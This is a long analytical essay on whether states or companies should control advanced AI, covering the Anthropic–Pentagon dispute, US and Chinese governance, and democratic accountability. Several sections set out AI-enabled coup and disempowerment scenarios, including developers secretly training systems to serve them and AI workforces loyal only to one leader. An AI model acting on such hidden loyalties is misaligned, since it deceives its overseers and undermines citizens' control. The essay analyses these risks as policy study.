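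Competition law would normally obstruct a merger of the leading developers, though the Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors and protect them from antitrust suits. Confiscation is the most difficult option. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even in wartime. The Fifth Amendment also entitles owners to just compensation, and Congress would need to vote again to pay for a company that investors value at over a trillion dollars. The government couldn't make the researchers stay after it took the data centres.

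An open seizure would require legislators to debate and vote, while officials can pursue most of the softer routes by themselves. For citizens who rely on their legislature, a quiet series of contracts and threats may therefore be worse than an open nationalisation.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for defence users permitted foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these prohibitions were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or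 directly see how the Pentagon used the model. This finding does not fit McGarry's account, in which the company wanted a technical means of restraining the government.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called the concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain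 risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers later retreated from this, saying contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department.

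The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within weeks, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin also thought officials had not behaved as though they feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential, and after the ban the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract. MeriTalk notes that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier lawfully.

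The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under the other statute, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the majority did not doubt the company's noble intentions. They held that whether a supplier is a risk depends on what it does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

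The statutes differ, and the judges also differ on how to treat what Anthropic might do to future models. Anthropic cannot interfere with a model that the Pentagon already runs, but it trains the next one. Lin wanted some reason to believe that the company would sabotage that model. Katsas found it enough that Anthropic builds restrictions into its models and might build in more.

Both rulings stand for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the second designation as binding, and suggests that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026,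 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Both sides claimed to be defending democracy. Trump and Hegseth said that the elected commander-in-chief runs the military, which is true. Anthropic said it was resisting a use of AI that would undermine democratic values, and it may have been. But the question of whether the state may watch its own population with AI went first to negotiators in a contract dispute and then to two courts. The courts had to rule on procurement law, free speech and fair procedure, and neither had to decide whether such surveillance was acceptable. Anthropic's refusal also protected nobody from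 surveillance if Hegseth could get the same service from a competitor.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". According to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*, the force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and then produced the four-page memorandum that justified the designation.

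The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so the report is due in about February 2027. At its first meeting, the force adopted a charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists these as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The force also told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Trump promised that it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Unless the force must act on what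 they say, this is public input that officials are free to ignore.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a memorandum that assigns the task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. When the task force asks, federal prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges. It will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". This lets a small group of political appointees see, and perhaps influence, which AI cases go ahead.

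On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, all signatories of a voluntary White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The administration is asking the companies to supervise themselves under its oversight, while they continue to run the models.

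### State control in China

China's government controls what AI services may tell the public without having to own the companies that offer them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In 2024 a national standards committee published specific tests for models. A developer must test a model on at least 500 questions that it should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the time. The developer must also test at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, including some about China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these, which limits how far it can avoid political subjects by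 declining to answer.

Companies have little legal room to resist other demands, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. The Interim Measures let users complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules, but users did not choose the officials who wrote the measures and cannot vote them out.

### One project, several, or none

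Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argued against central control in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He mainly opposed a global AI regulator, which he thought unwise and unlikely to work, since many countries would refuse to hold back while their adversaries advanced. He preferred many overlapping bodies, informal standards and constant communication. The same reasoning counts against a single national project, because no competitor would expose its mistakes. It is less persuasive about espionage, because informal standards won't stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a model's weights.

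Some writers on the left want public ownership for reasons that have little to do with war. In *Platform Capitalism* (2017), Nick Srnicek argued that states should build digital platforms and run them as public utilities, owned by the people rather than by shareholders. He wrote about companies such as Google and Facebook, but his argument applies at least as well to models that companies trained on the public's writing. He added that public platforms must be independent of the state's surveillance apparatus. A project under the defence and intelligence agencies would fail that condition, so a person can support public ownership without supporting Aschenbrenner's version of it.

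There are also strategic reasons to doubt that a Manhattan Project for AI is inevitable. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would try to stop the United States from racing to permanent dominance. Huge data centres are easy to find, and a rival could sabotage them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the race are also reasons not to run it. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, then racing for it raises the risk of war with the loser, of losing control of a system built in haste, and of giving a few people enough power to end democracy at home. Both arguments show that a race would be unwise. Governments might race anyway, but the arguments suggest that officials who understood the danger as well as Aschenbrenner hopes might choose a treaty or a slower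 pace.

If governments intervene, they could merge the Western AGI projects or keep several going. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, compared these options in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end racing between Western companies, but it might frighten China into racing harder. A single project would have fewer sites to guard but would attract the most determined attacks. Hadshar and Davidson found these effects hard to predict. It was clearer to them that a merger would concentrate power by removing the competitors that check one another, and they leaned against a merger mainly for this reason.

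The Anthropic dispute complicates that conclusion. Competition protects customers from a developer that overcharges or censors them because they can switch to another, but the state is also a customer and can switch too. Hegseth could dismiss one supplier's conditions because others had none. Companies could restrain a government only if they all refused the same thing, or if a law imposed the limit on all of them. A single project would be worse in another way, because a government that had absorbed every developer would have no outside supplier left to refuse it in public.

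### Where the chain from voters to the project breaks

Defenders of state control answer that citizens already direct their government by delegation. In 2000, the political scientist Kaare Strøm described democracy as a chain in which each link hands power to the next and can hold it to account. For an American AGI project, voters would elect Congress and the president, Congress would write the laws and provide the money, the president and his officials would give instructions, and the project's staff would carry them out. Strøm lists four ways for those who delegate to keep control: specifying the task, choosing agents carefully, requiring reports, and giving somebody else the power to block a decision.

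When the reports are secret, voters may have no influence over the project even if every link in the chain of accountability is legally intact. If a senator learns in a closed hearing that the project is training a model to monitor journalists, she can question officials in that hearing and try to cut the budget. But she can't campaign on it or warn voters, and she may be unable to ask an outside engineer whether the officials' explanation makes sense. Her constituents will judge her at the next election without knowing about the most important vote she cast.

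The power to block is weaker when events move quickly. Hegseth's ultimatum gave Anthropic three days. Lin's final judgment came six months after the ultimatum, and the appeals court's came after seven. Voters can change the House of Representatives every two years and the president every four. Judges can act faster, as Lin did when she suspended the measures in March, but someone with the right to sue has to know that there is something to stop. If a project replaced its strongest model every few months, its operators might already have retired a system by the time an election decided what to do with it.

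### The atomic bomb and civilian control

Aschenbrenner's model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but he wants to avoid its secrecy. He says that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the project, though a few members of Congress did. The army hid the cost, about $2 billion by the end of the war, inside larger military budgets. By February 1944 the sums had grown so large that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed three leaders of the House, and a few senators learned of it in June. These members then got the money approved by colleagues who did not know what it was for.

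Henry Wallace, vice president until January 1945, had belonged to the small group that set atomic policy, but his successor, Harry Truman, had not been told about the bomb. In 1943, as a senator leading an inquiry into wartime waste, Truman had asked about some huge unexplained plants. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to leave the matter alone, and he did. Truman learned what the plants were making only after Roosevelt died in April 1945 and he became president, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

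The Manhattan Project kept the formal chain of delegation intact. An elected president approved it, a civilian secretary oversaw it and Congress voted the money. But the senator whose job was to investigate such spending could not find out what it bought, and most of those who voted for it knew too little to make an informed decision to refuse. Wartime secrecy may have been justified, because Germany might have been building a bomb too. Even so, a defender of delegation then has to admit that citizens gave up their control for a while, and explain how they would get it back.

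The public could debate the atomic bomb only after Hiroshima. The War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy, but many Manhattan Project scientists lobbied against it, and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead. In January 1947, a commission of five civilians, whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed, took over the army's plants and materials. The government kept its monopoly on material that could fuel a bomb. The Act required the commission to keep a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed".

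The act repaired the links between Congress and the project, but not the link between Congress and the voters. It made a broad class of atomic information secret by default. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Officials argued about it for three months, mostly in secret, and in January 1950 Truman announced that work would go ahead. Citizens learned of the decision after he had made it. The commission also had to promote nuclear power while regulating its safety, a conflict of interest that lasted until Congress split it up in the 1970s.

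A legislature that wanted a state AGI project could adopt the same right to information and give its committee independent engineers to interpret what it received. It could also bar the agency that builds the models from judging whether they are safe. The custody rules would be harder to adopt. The commission controlled bombs by controlling uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and which inspectors can weigh, but inspectors can't account for copies of a model's weights by physical measurement.

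### The five questions for each holder

These answers assume an American project under an elected government, and American companies under the law as it stands in late 2026.

| Question | State as holder | Company as holder |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Partly: legislators can force a debate if they know of the issue | No: executives and investors choose, unless a law intervenes |
| Equal say | Partly: citizens vote, but on many issues at once | No: shareholders vote by wealth, and customers have no vote |
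| Effect | Partly, and unknown in secret programmes | Partly, through regulation and the threat of lost custom |
| Goodwill | Partly: courts and elections can overrule officials | No, unless a law or court compels the company |
| Durability | Unproven | Unproven |

In principle, state control is better for citizens than company control, most clearly because it gives them a more equal say. Yet most of the ways citizens can control a company also depend on the state, which can regulate, sue or break up a company that defies them. If the state itself controls AGI, citizens have to rely on one part of the state to restrain another. That may work well where courts and legislators are independent and informed. But where the ruler appoints the judges and intimidates the legislature, putting the state in charge takes AGI away from one of the few organisations that could have refused the ruler's orders.

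Lin's ruling is the best American evidence so far on whether restraining the government depends on its goodwill. The ruling told a reluctant administration to lift one of its measures against Anthropic, though another court let a similar measure stand. But Anthropic sued over its own speech, reputation and contracts. An ordinary American who feared that the Pentagon would use AI to watch her had no contract to sue over, and would have struggled to prove that anyone was watching.

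## How control from above can stop answering to citizens

When Judge Lin ordered the administration to lift a measure against Anthropic, she had no police force of her own to enforce the order. A court's order takes effect because officials carry it out, and because anyone tempted to ignore it expects colleagues to refuse to go along. Elections likewise depend on people to count the votes honestly and on soldiers not to intervene for the loser. Rulers also need citizens for money, because most of a modern state's income comes from people who work. AGI could free rulers from needing people either to carry out orders or to fund the state. Machines might replace the people who carry out orders quite suddenly, while citizens would probably lose their economic importance more slowly, and either change could begin without anyone breaking the law.

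### When rulers no longer need people to obey

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided force, and citizens got in their way. Enough legislators reached the chamber to vote 190 to 0 against the decree, which lasted about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited the decree's defeat to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

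In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what could happen if machines replaced people like those soldiers. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computer systems, and that can also run robots. They say this is far beyond the AI that existed when they wrote in April 2025. Such AI would bring three new risk factors for coups, including in established democracies.

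One is an AI workforce that is loyal only to whoever heads an institution. Heads of state and senior officers could exploit this most easily, because they already have the right to give orders. Suppose a country hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots because of tension with a rival. The president says the robots should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. The designers train them to follow both the law and the president, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says this arrangement might be entirely legal in the United States. He thinks it would go against the intention of the constitution, which limits the president's control of the military, but its drafters did not have a robot army in mind.

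A president with such a force would rarely need to shoot anybody. Davidson expects him to ignore one check on his power after another, and to have the robots send protesters home. AI systems would replace officials who refused to cooperate. Each success would persuade more people that resistance was pointless.

AI developers, especially their leaders, could also train a system to serve them secretly while appearing to serve the army or ministry that uses it.

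The remaining risk factor is that a few people could have far more capable AI than everyone else. Company executives and senior government officials are the most likely to benefit. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as training costs rise, and a developer whose AI can do AI research might get far ahead of the rest. Access could also narrow inside the leading organisation. It might keep its most dangerous systems from ordinary staff for good security reasons, while its chief executive or the president insisted on full access. Once AI did the research, few human researchers would be left to notice and report problems.

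A head of state could use this advantage without any robots. Political scientists distinguish a military coup, in which soldiers seize power, from an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own office one at a time. Davidson considers mature democracies quite safe from military coups but less so from executive ones, and his main example is Venezuela, a long-standing democracy that became an authoritarian state. Such a leader has to outmanoeuvre courts, parties and newspapers for years. It would help him to have cheap administrative labour and better strategic advice than his opponents could get. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With enough AI officials, a president could, under existing law, have every opponent's tax returns examined for errors while leaving his friends' returns alone.

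The route for a company is more speculative. Forethought imagines a firm that automates its own staff, makes years of technological progress within months, and builds a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive switches the factories to making drones. Davidson admits that there is little historical precedent for this. American fruit companies helped overthrow governments in Central America, but those were poor countries with weak states.

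### Why nuclear weapons are a poor guide

AGI could do the ordinary work of ruling, which has always needed people's cooperation. A leader with nuclear weapons still needs many thousands of people to arrest judges, staff ministries and patrol streets, and a threat to destroy the capital is of little use to someone who wants to govern from it. So the fact that no leader has used a nuclear arsenal to seize power at home does not show that a democracy can safely own any decisive weapon. Aschenbrenner's trust in the military chain of command relies on a similar inference and has the same weakness.

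Davidson knows of no weapons company that has used its own products to stage a coup, and he gives two reasons. Weapons need soldiers to operate them, and in countries like the United States those soldiers are committed to the rule of law. Each military also buys from several companies, which would have to conspire together. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and the second protection would weaken if one developer's AI designed most of the equipment, even if several companies manufactured it.

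### How demanding the coup argument is

The historical half of this argument is well supported, since coups and crackdowns have always needed people to take part. The rest is a forecast that holds only if AI surpasses human experts in several fields at once, robots become good enough to replace soldiers, and armies deploy them without adequate safeguards.

Replacing every soldier with robots would be especially hard, because robots need power, spare parts and repairs, and people can withhold these as long as they are the ones providing them. Forethought answers that a plotter needs only part of the army. In the past, a few battalions have been enough when the others did not intervene. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's study of military coups, which found that soldiers tend to join whichever side they expect to win. If a tenth of a force obeyed the plotter and the rest did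 nothing in the confusion, the coup might succeed. So citizens could lose the protection of soldiers' refusal well before every soldier was replaced.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, objects that other people would have powerful AI too and could use it to stop the plot. Forethought largely agrees, so it treats exclusive access as a danger in its own right. When several organisations have comparable systems, each can examine the others' work and warn of an attempt. This is a reason not to merge developers into one national project. The same AI could therefore be dangerous in one country and manageable in another, depending on how many independent bodies had access to it.

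Forethought thinks that rules about whom such systems obey could greatly reduce the risk, provided they exist before the systems do. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, puts more emphasis on choice. It accepts that concentrated power could be the "default path" for AI, because larger and more expensive systems tend to be more capable. But it argues that this doesn't settle who governs, since legislators and institutions can decide how much efficiency or safety to trade for individual freedom. This is a fair reply to the claim that a coup is inevitable, though Forethought doesn't make that claim. The essay is less reassuring about timing, because legislators can make that choice only while others still have to obey them.

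### When rulers no longer need people's work

Citizens could also lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that ordinary competition could cause this even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Their argument has six steps, some better supported by evidence than others.

| Step | Standing in late 2026 |
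|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will | A reading of history that few would reject |
| People keep them that way on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions need their labour | Plausible history; scholars dispute how much the need for labour matters |
| As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken | Forecast |
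| Where institutions already gain from harming people, AI helps them do it more effectively | Forecast, with precedents in addictive online content |
| Failure spreads, for instance when rich companies change the law | Forecast, with precedents such as tobacco lobbying |
| People permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes | Forecast, and the most speculative step |

Kulveit and colleagues base their account of the state on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced responsive government partly to rulers' need for money and soldiers. A state has a reason to build schools if it needs skilled workers, and to give ordinary people the vote if it needs a willing army. They add that most government depends on voluntary compliance, and that even dictators need human police, who might one day refuse orders. AI could supply the revenue, watch the population and protect the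 rulers. It could also draft and interpret laws until few people could follow them without its help.

The result might look like good government for a long time. Crime could fall, services could improve and elections could continue on schedule. But politicians would come to defer to AI systems, as Lazar and Pascal also expect. An official reviewing a citizen's complaint about a decision would need another AI system to understand the decision. Protests would put less pressure on a government that could predict them and did not need the protesters' labor. This could happen without anyone wanting power, and politicians would lose influence along with voters.

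Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a similar scenario in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), but with human winners. They argue that powerful actors, meaning states, corporations and bureaucracies, look after people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can threaten the actors' hold on power. In their scenario, once AI can do the work more cheaply, revenue comes from AI instead of workers, so schools, roads and fair courts stop paying for themselves. Powerful actors spend less on them, and people who have lost their income find it harder to demand anything. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people badly.

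Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse. An oil ruler still needs people to run his army and ministries, and he knows the oil will run out, so he has some reason to develop other industries. AI would keep improving, and it could also replace the soldiers and officials.

The two accounts imply different tasks for a designer. If Drago and Laine are right, the main task is to change who receives the income from AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an allowance, people would have money but would depend on the state for it. The state would then have the economic leverage over citizens that they used to have over the state. Public wealth funds, which would pay citizens from shares in AI companies, have the same problem.

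### What would happen to American tax revenue

A government's dependence on workers can be estimated from official figures. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the US federal government collected about $5.23 trillion. Individual income taxes brought in $2.66 trillion and payroll taxes $1.75 trillion, together 84 per cent of the total. Income tax also falls on investments and business profits, so this estimate assumes that two-thirds of it comes from wages. On that assumption, taxes on work raised about $3.5 trillion, or 67 per cent of federal revenue.

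American wages total roughly $13 trillion a year. Suppose companies replace some workers with AI, and the wages they used to pay become profit for the owners of AI. Suppose also that the government taxes that profit at the present corporate rate of 21 per cent and nothing else changes.

| Share of wages that moves to AI owners | Taxes on work | Tax on the new AI profits | Total revenue | Workers' share of revenue |
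|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.5 trillion | None | $5.2 trillion | 67% |
| 25% | $2.6 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $5.0 trillion | 52% |
| 50% | $1.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $4.8 trillion | 36% |
| 90% | $0.4 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | 8% |

A long general strike would soon leave the government short of money in the first row, but in the last row the government would lose 8 per cent of its income, which it could borrow. Total revenue falls as income shifts from wages to profit because the government taxes work more heavily than profit. Congress could make up the lost revenue in every row by taxing the new profits at about 27 per cent instead of 21. But the government would then depend even more on a few companies, which could ask for something in return.

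The example leaves out a good deal, including the tax that owners pay on dividends and the AI shares that some workers would own. It also assumes that the economy stays the same size. If AI made the economy grow while wages did not, the workers' share would be smaller than the table shows. The movement of wages is an assumption, and the tax figures are no guide to its likely size.

Drago and Laine suggest that people will know the curse is taking hold when a country's revenue looks like a resource exporter's. They put oil at about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. In the 50 per cent row, the new AI profits supply 28 per cent of federal revenue, so the United States would depend on AI about as much as Norway depends on oil. Norway is one of the most democratic countries in the world, so it is unclear how far revenue alone determines who has power.

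### What oil has done to democracy

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the link in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and region. He found some support for three explanations. Oil governments could tax little and spend freely, so people had less reason to demand a say. These governments could also afford larger security forces. And oil wealth did not move people into the industrial and service jobs that had helped people elsewhere organise and make demands.

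Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing Kuwait with Denmark cannot separate the effect of oil from everything else in the two countries' histories. They therefore followed each country over time, using data from as far back as 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as it came to rely on oil or minerals. In general it did not, and some of their tests suggested that resources had helped democracy.

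Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that such a long series mixes two eras. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised the industry and began to collect that profit themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely after that change. If they are right, oil money does the most harm when the government receives it. A state project that owned both the most capable AI and its profits could carry a similar risk.

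Most of this evidence concerns dictatorships, which oil appears to help survive. There is less evidence that oil destroys established democracies. Norway adopted its constitution in 1814, had parliamentary government from 1884 and gave women the vote on equal terms in 1913, all before its first big oil discovery in 1969. By then it had parties, courts and a civil service that could argue in public about the money. A democracy that starts in good order has a better chance of surviving, but it can still fail. Venezuela had also been a democracy for decades, with oil throughout, before its leaders dismantled the checks on their power.

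Dictators with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had oil income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they judge that their survival depends on it, and Oman's sultan had come to power during a rebellion.

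Omanis gained hospitals and schools without gaining control of the government, and their ruler may have provided these services because a discontented population was dangerous. A ruler with police automated by AGI might not feel that danger. The oil evidence cannot show how such a ruler would behave, because every oil state so far has needed human guards. Norway's record shows that a democracy can survive a large income from something other than labour. It doesn't show whether a democracy can survive when the state needs no labour at all, because Norwegians still pay most of the taxes and do nearly all of the state's work.

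### Whether votes depend on being useful

Many people have political power without being economically useful. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. The poorer half of American taxpayers paid about 3 per cent of federal income tax in 2022, but each of their votes counted as much as a billionaire's. Constitutions give rights to citizens, and courts uphold those rights regardless of how much tax a claimant has paid. On this view, Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine mistake why people first won the vote for why they keep it.

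Pensioners show that a group can keep its political rights without economic leverage of its own, but that doesn't mean a whole population could. Pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to be old one day and would object if the government stopped counting old people's votes. If AI replaced those workers, soldiers and officials, nobody with leverage would be left to object on anyone's behalf. No country has been in that position, so both sides are guessing how well habit and law would hold up when nobody powerful needs them.

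Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to decide less because the important choices will happen elsewhere, not because governments will abolish elections. This may already be happening in a mild form. A 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with policy on 1,779 questions in the United States. It found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect after accounting for the wishes of affluent people and organised interests. Other political scientists replied that average and affluent Americans usually want the same thing, so average citizens often get their way regardless. Even if that is right, citizens have not had equal influence over policy, although their votes count equally.

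The slow argument also understates how much time voters would have. If people lose influence over decades, they will hold many elections in the meantime, and could use them to write protections into law while their work still matters. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each stage will look attractive. A country that keeps human officials when its rivals do not may fall behind, and companies that profit from automation will spend some of the profit on politics. These pressures are real, but most rich countries resisted similar ones when they limited child labour and working hours, even though competitors could have undercut them.

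### Whether human work will stay valuable

If employers still need people, much of the slow argument fails. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, through electricity, cars and computers. Each automated some tasks and left people to do others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow the same course. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations will take decades to absorb it and that more and more jobs will consist of directing and checking AI systems. Early figures are consistent with this view. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the mix of American jobs had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it had after earlier technologies arrived.

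Those figures describe the AI of 2025, while the slow argument is about AI that can do nearly everything. Wages could even rise before AI reaches that point. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a simple economic model in which wages grow as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before the last of those tasks disappears. Years of good wages would therefore fit both the optimists' view and the pessimists', so the forecast is hard to test in time.

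People may also prefer a human for some work, as most parents would prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that demand for teachers doesn't pay for schools, since parents also need an income, or a government with some reason to spend money on their children. This reply is persuasive if nearly everyone has lost their wages, but weaker if many people still earn money by doing things for one another, since they could then pay teachers themselves.

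Labour's share of income matters more for citizen sovereignty than the level of wages, though this debate often conflates the two. *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), by the economist Pascual Restrepo, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. People may still have jobs, and their wages settle at what it would cost to do the same work by computer, which could be more than they earn today. But the number of computers keeps growing and the number of people does not, so labour's share of total income falls towards zero. People in that economy could live comfortably and still be unable to affect anybody else by going on strike.

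*All Watched Over* questions whether present-day economics applies to such a world. People often value things because others do, so AI might change what counts as wealth. If human attention or approval became the scarce good, people would again have something to withhold. This is possible, but the essay doesn't explain what would make a government depend on that attention or approval, and no one yet knows.

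### A state too weak to protect anyone

Giving governments as little AI as possible could also endanger citizens, because a state that is too weak cannot stop others from dominating them. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a narrow corridor between a state that is too weak and one that is too strong. The state and society both keep trying to gain strength, so the balance between them never settles, and a new technology can upset it from outside.

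Bullock and colleagues use industrial work as an example of how technology shifts the balance of power between states and citizens. Research they cite found that manufacturing employment makes mass protest both more likely and harder to suppress. Democracies responded with social insurance and collective bargaining rights. This history supports the claim that citizens' leverage comes from their work, and it also shows that they can use temporary leverage to gain institutions that outlast the factories.

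AGI could strengthen either the state or its citizens. A government can act only on what it can observe, and AGI could let it observe nearly everything, including who met whom before a demonstration. But AI agents could also handle the searching, negotiating and record-keeping that make it hard for large groups to act together. A tenants' union or a citizens' movement might organise in an afternoon what used to take months, which could give it leverage that does not depend on anyone's job.

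The same tools would be available to companies and criminal networks. Bullock and colleagues worry that organisations built around AI could outperform public agencies until people stopped relying on the state. A company's AI might, for example, settle disputes, guard neighbourhoods and teach children better than the government did. Customers who could pay might be content for years, but they would have no vote if the company raised its prices or changed its rules, and people who couldn't pay would be left with police and courts that no longer worked. The company would also be hard to tax if its AI could hide profits faster than the tax office's software could find them.

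## Rules that bind whoever controls the system

A government or company can control an AI system and still be bound by limits. The proposed limits follow a rough sequence. Founders choose a legal form, then decide who may use the models. Later, the organisation publishes rules and lets outsiders check them, and it may train the models to refuse some orders. These limits are all easier to impose early, while whoever controls the system still needs investors and staff.

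### Who appoints the people at the top

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits, and it left the non-profit's board in control. The board's duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, and it could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. It used this power on 17 November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

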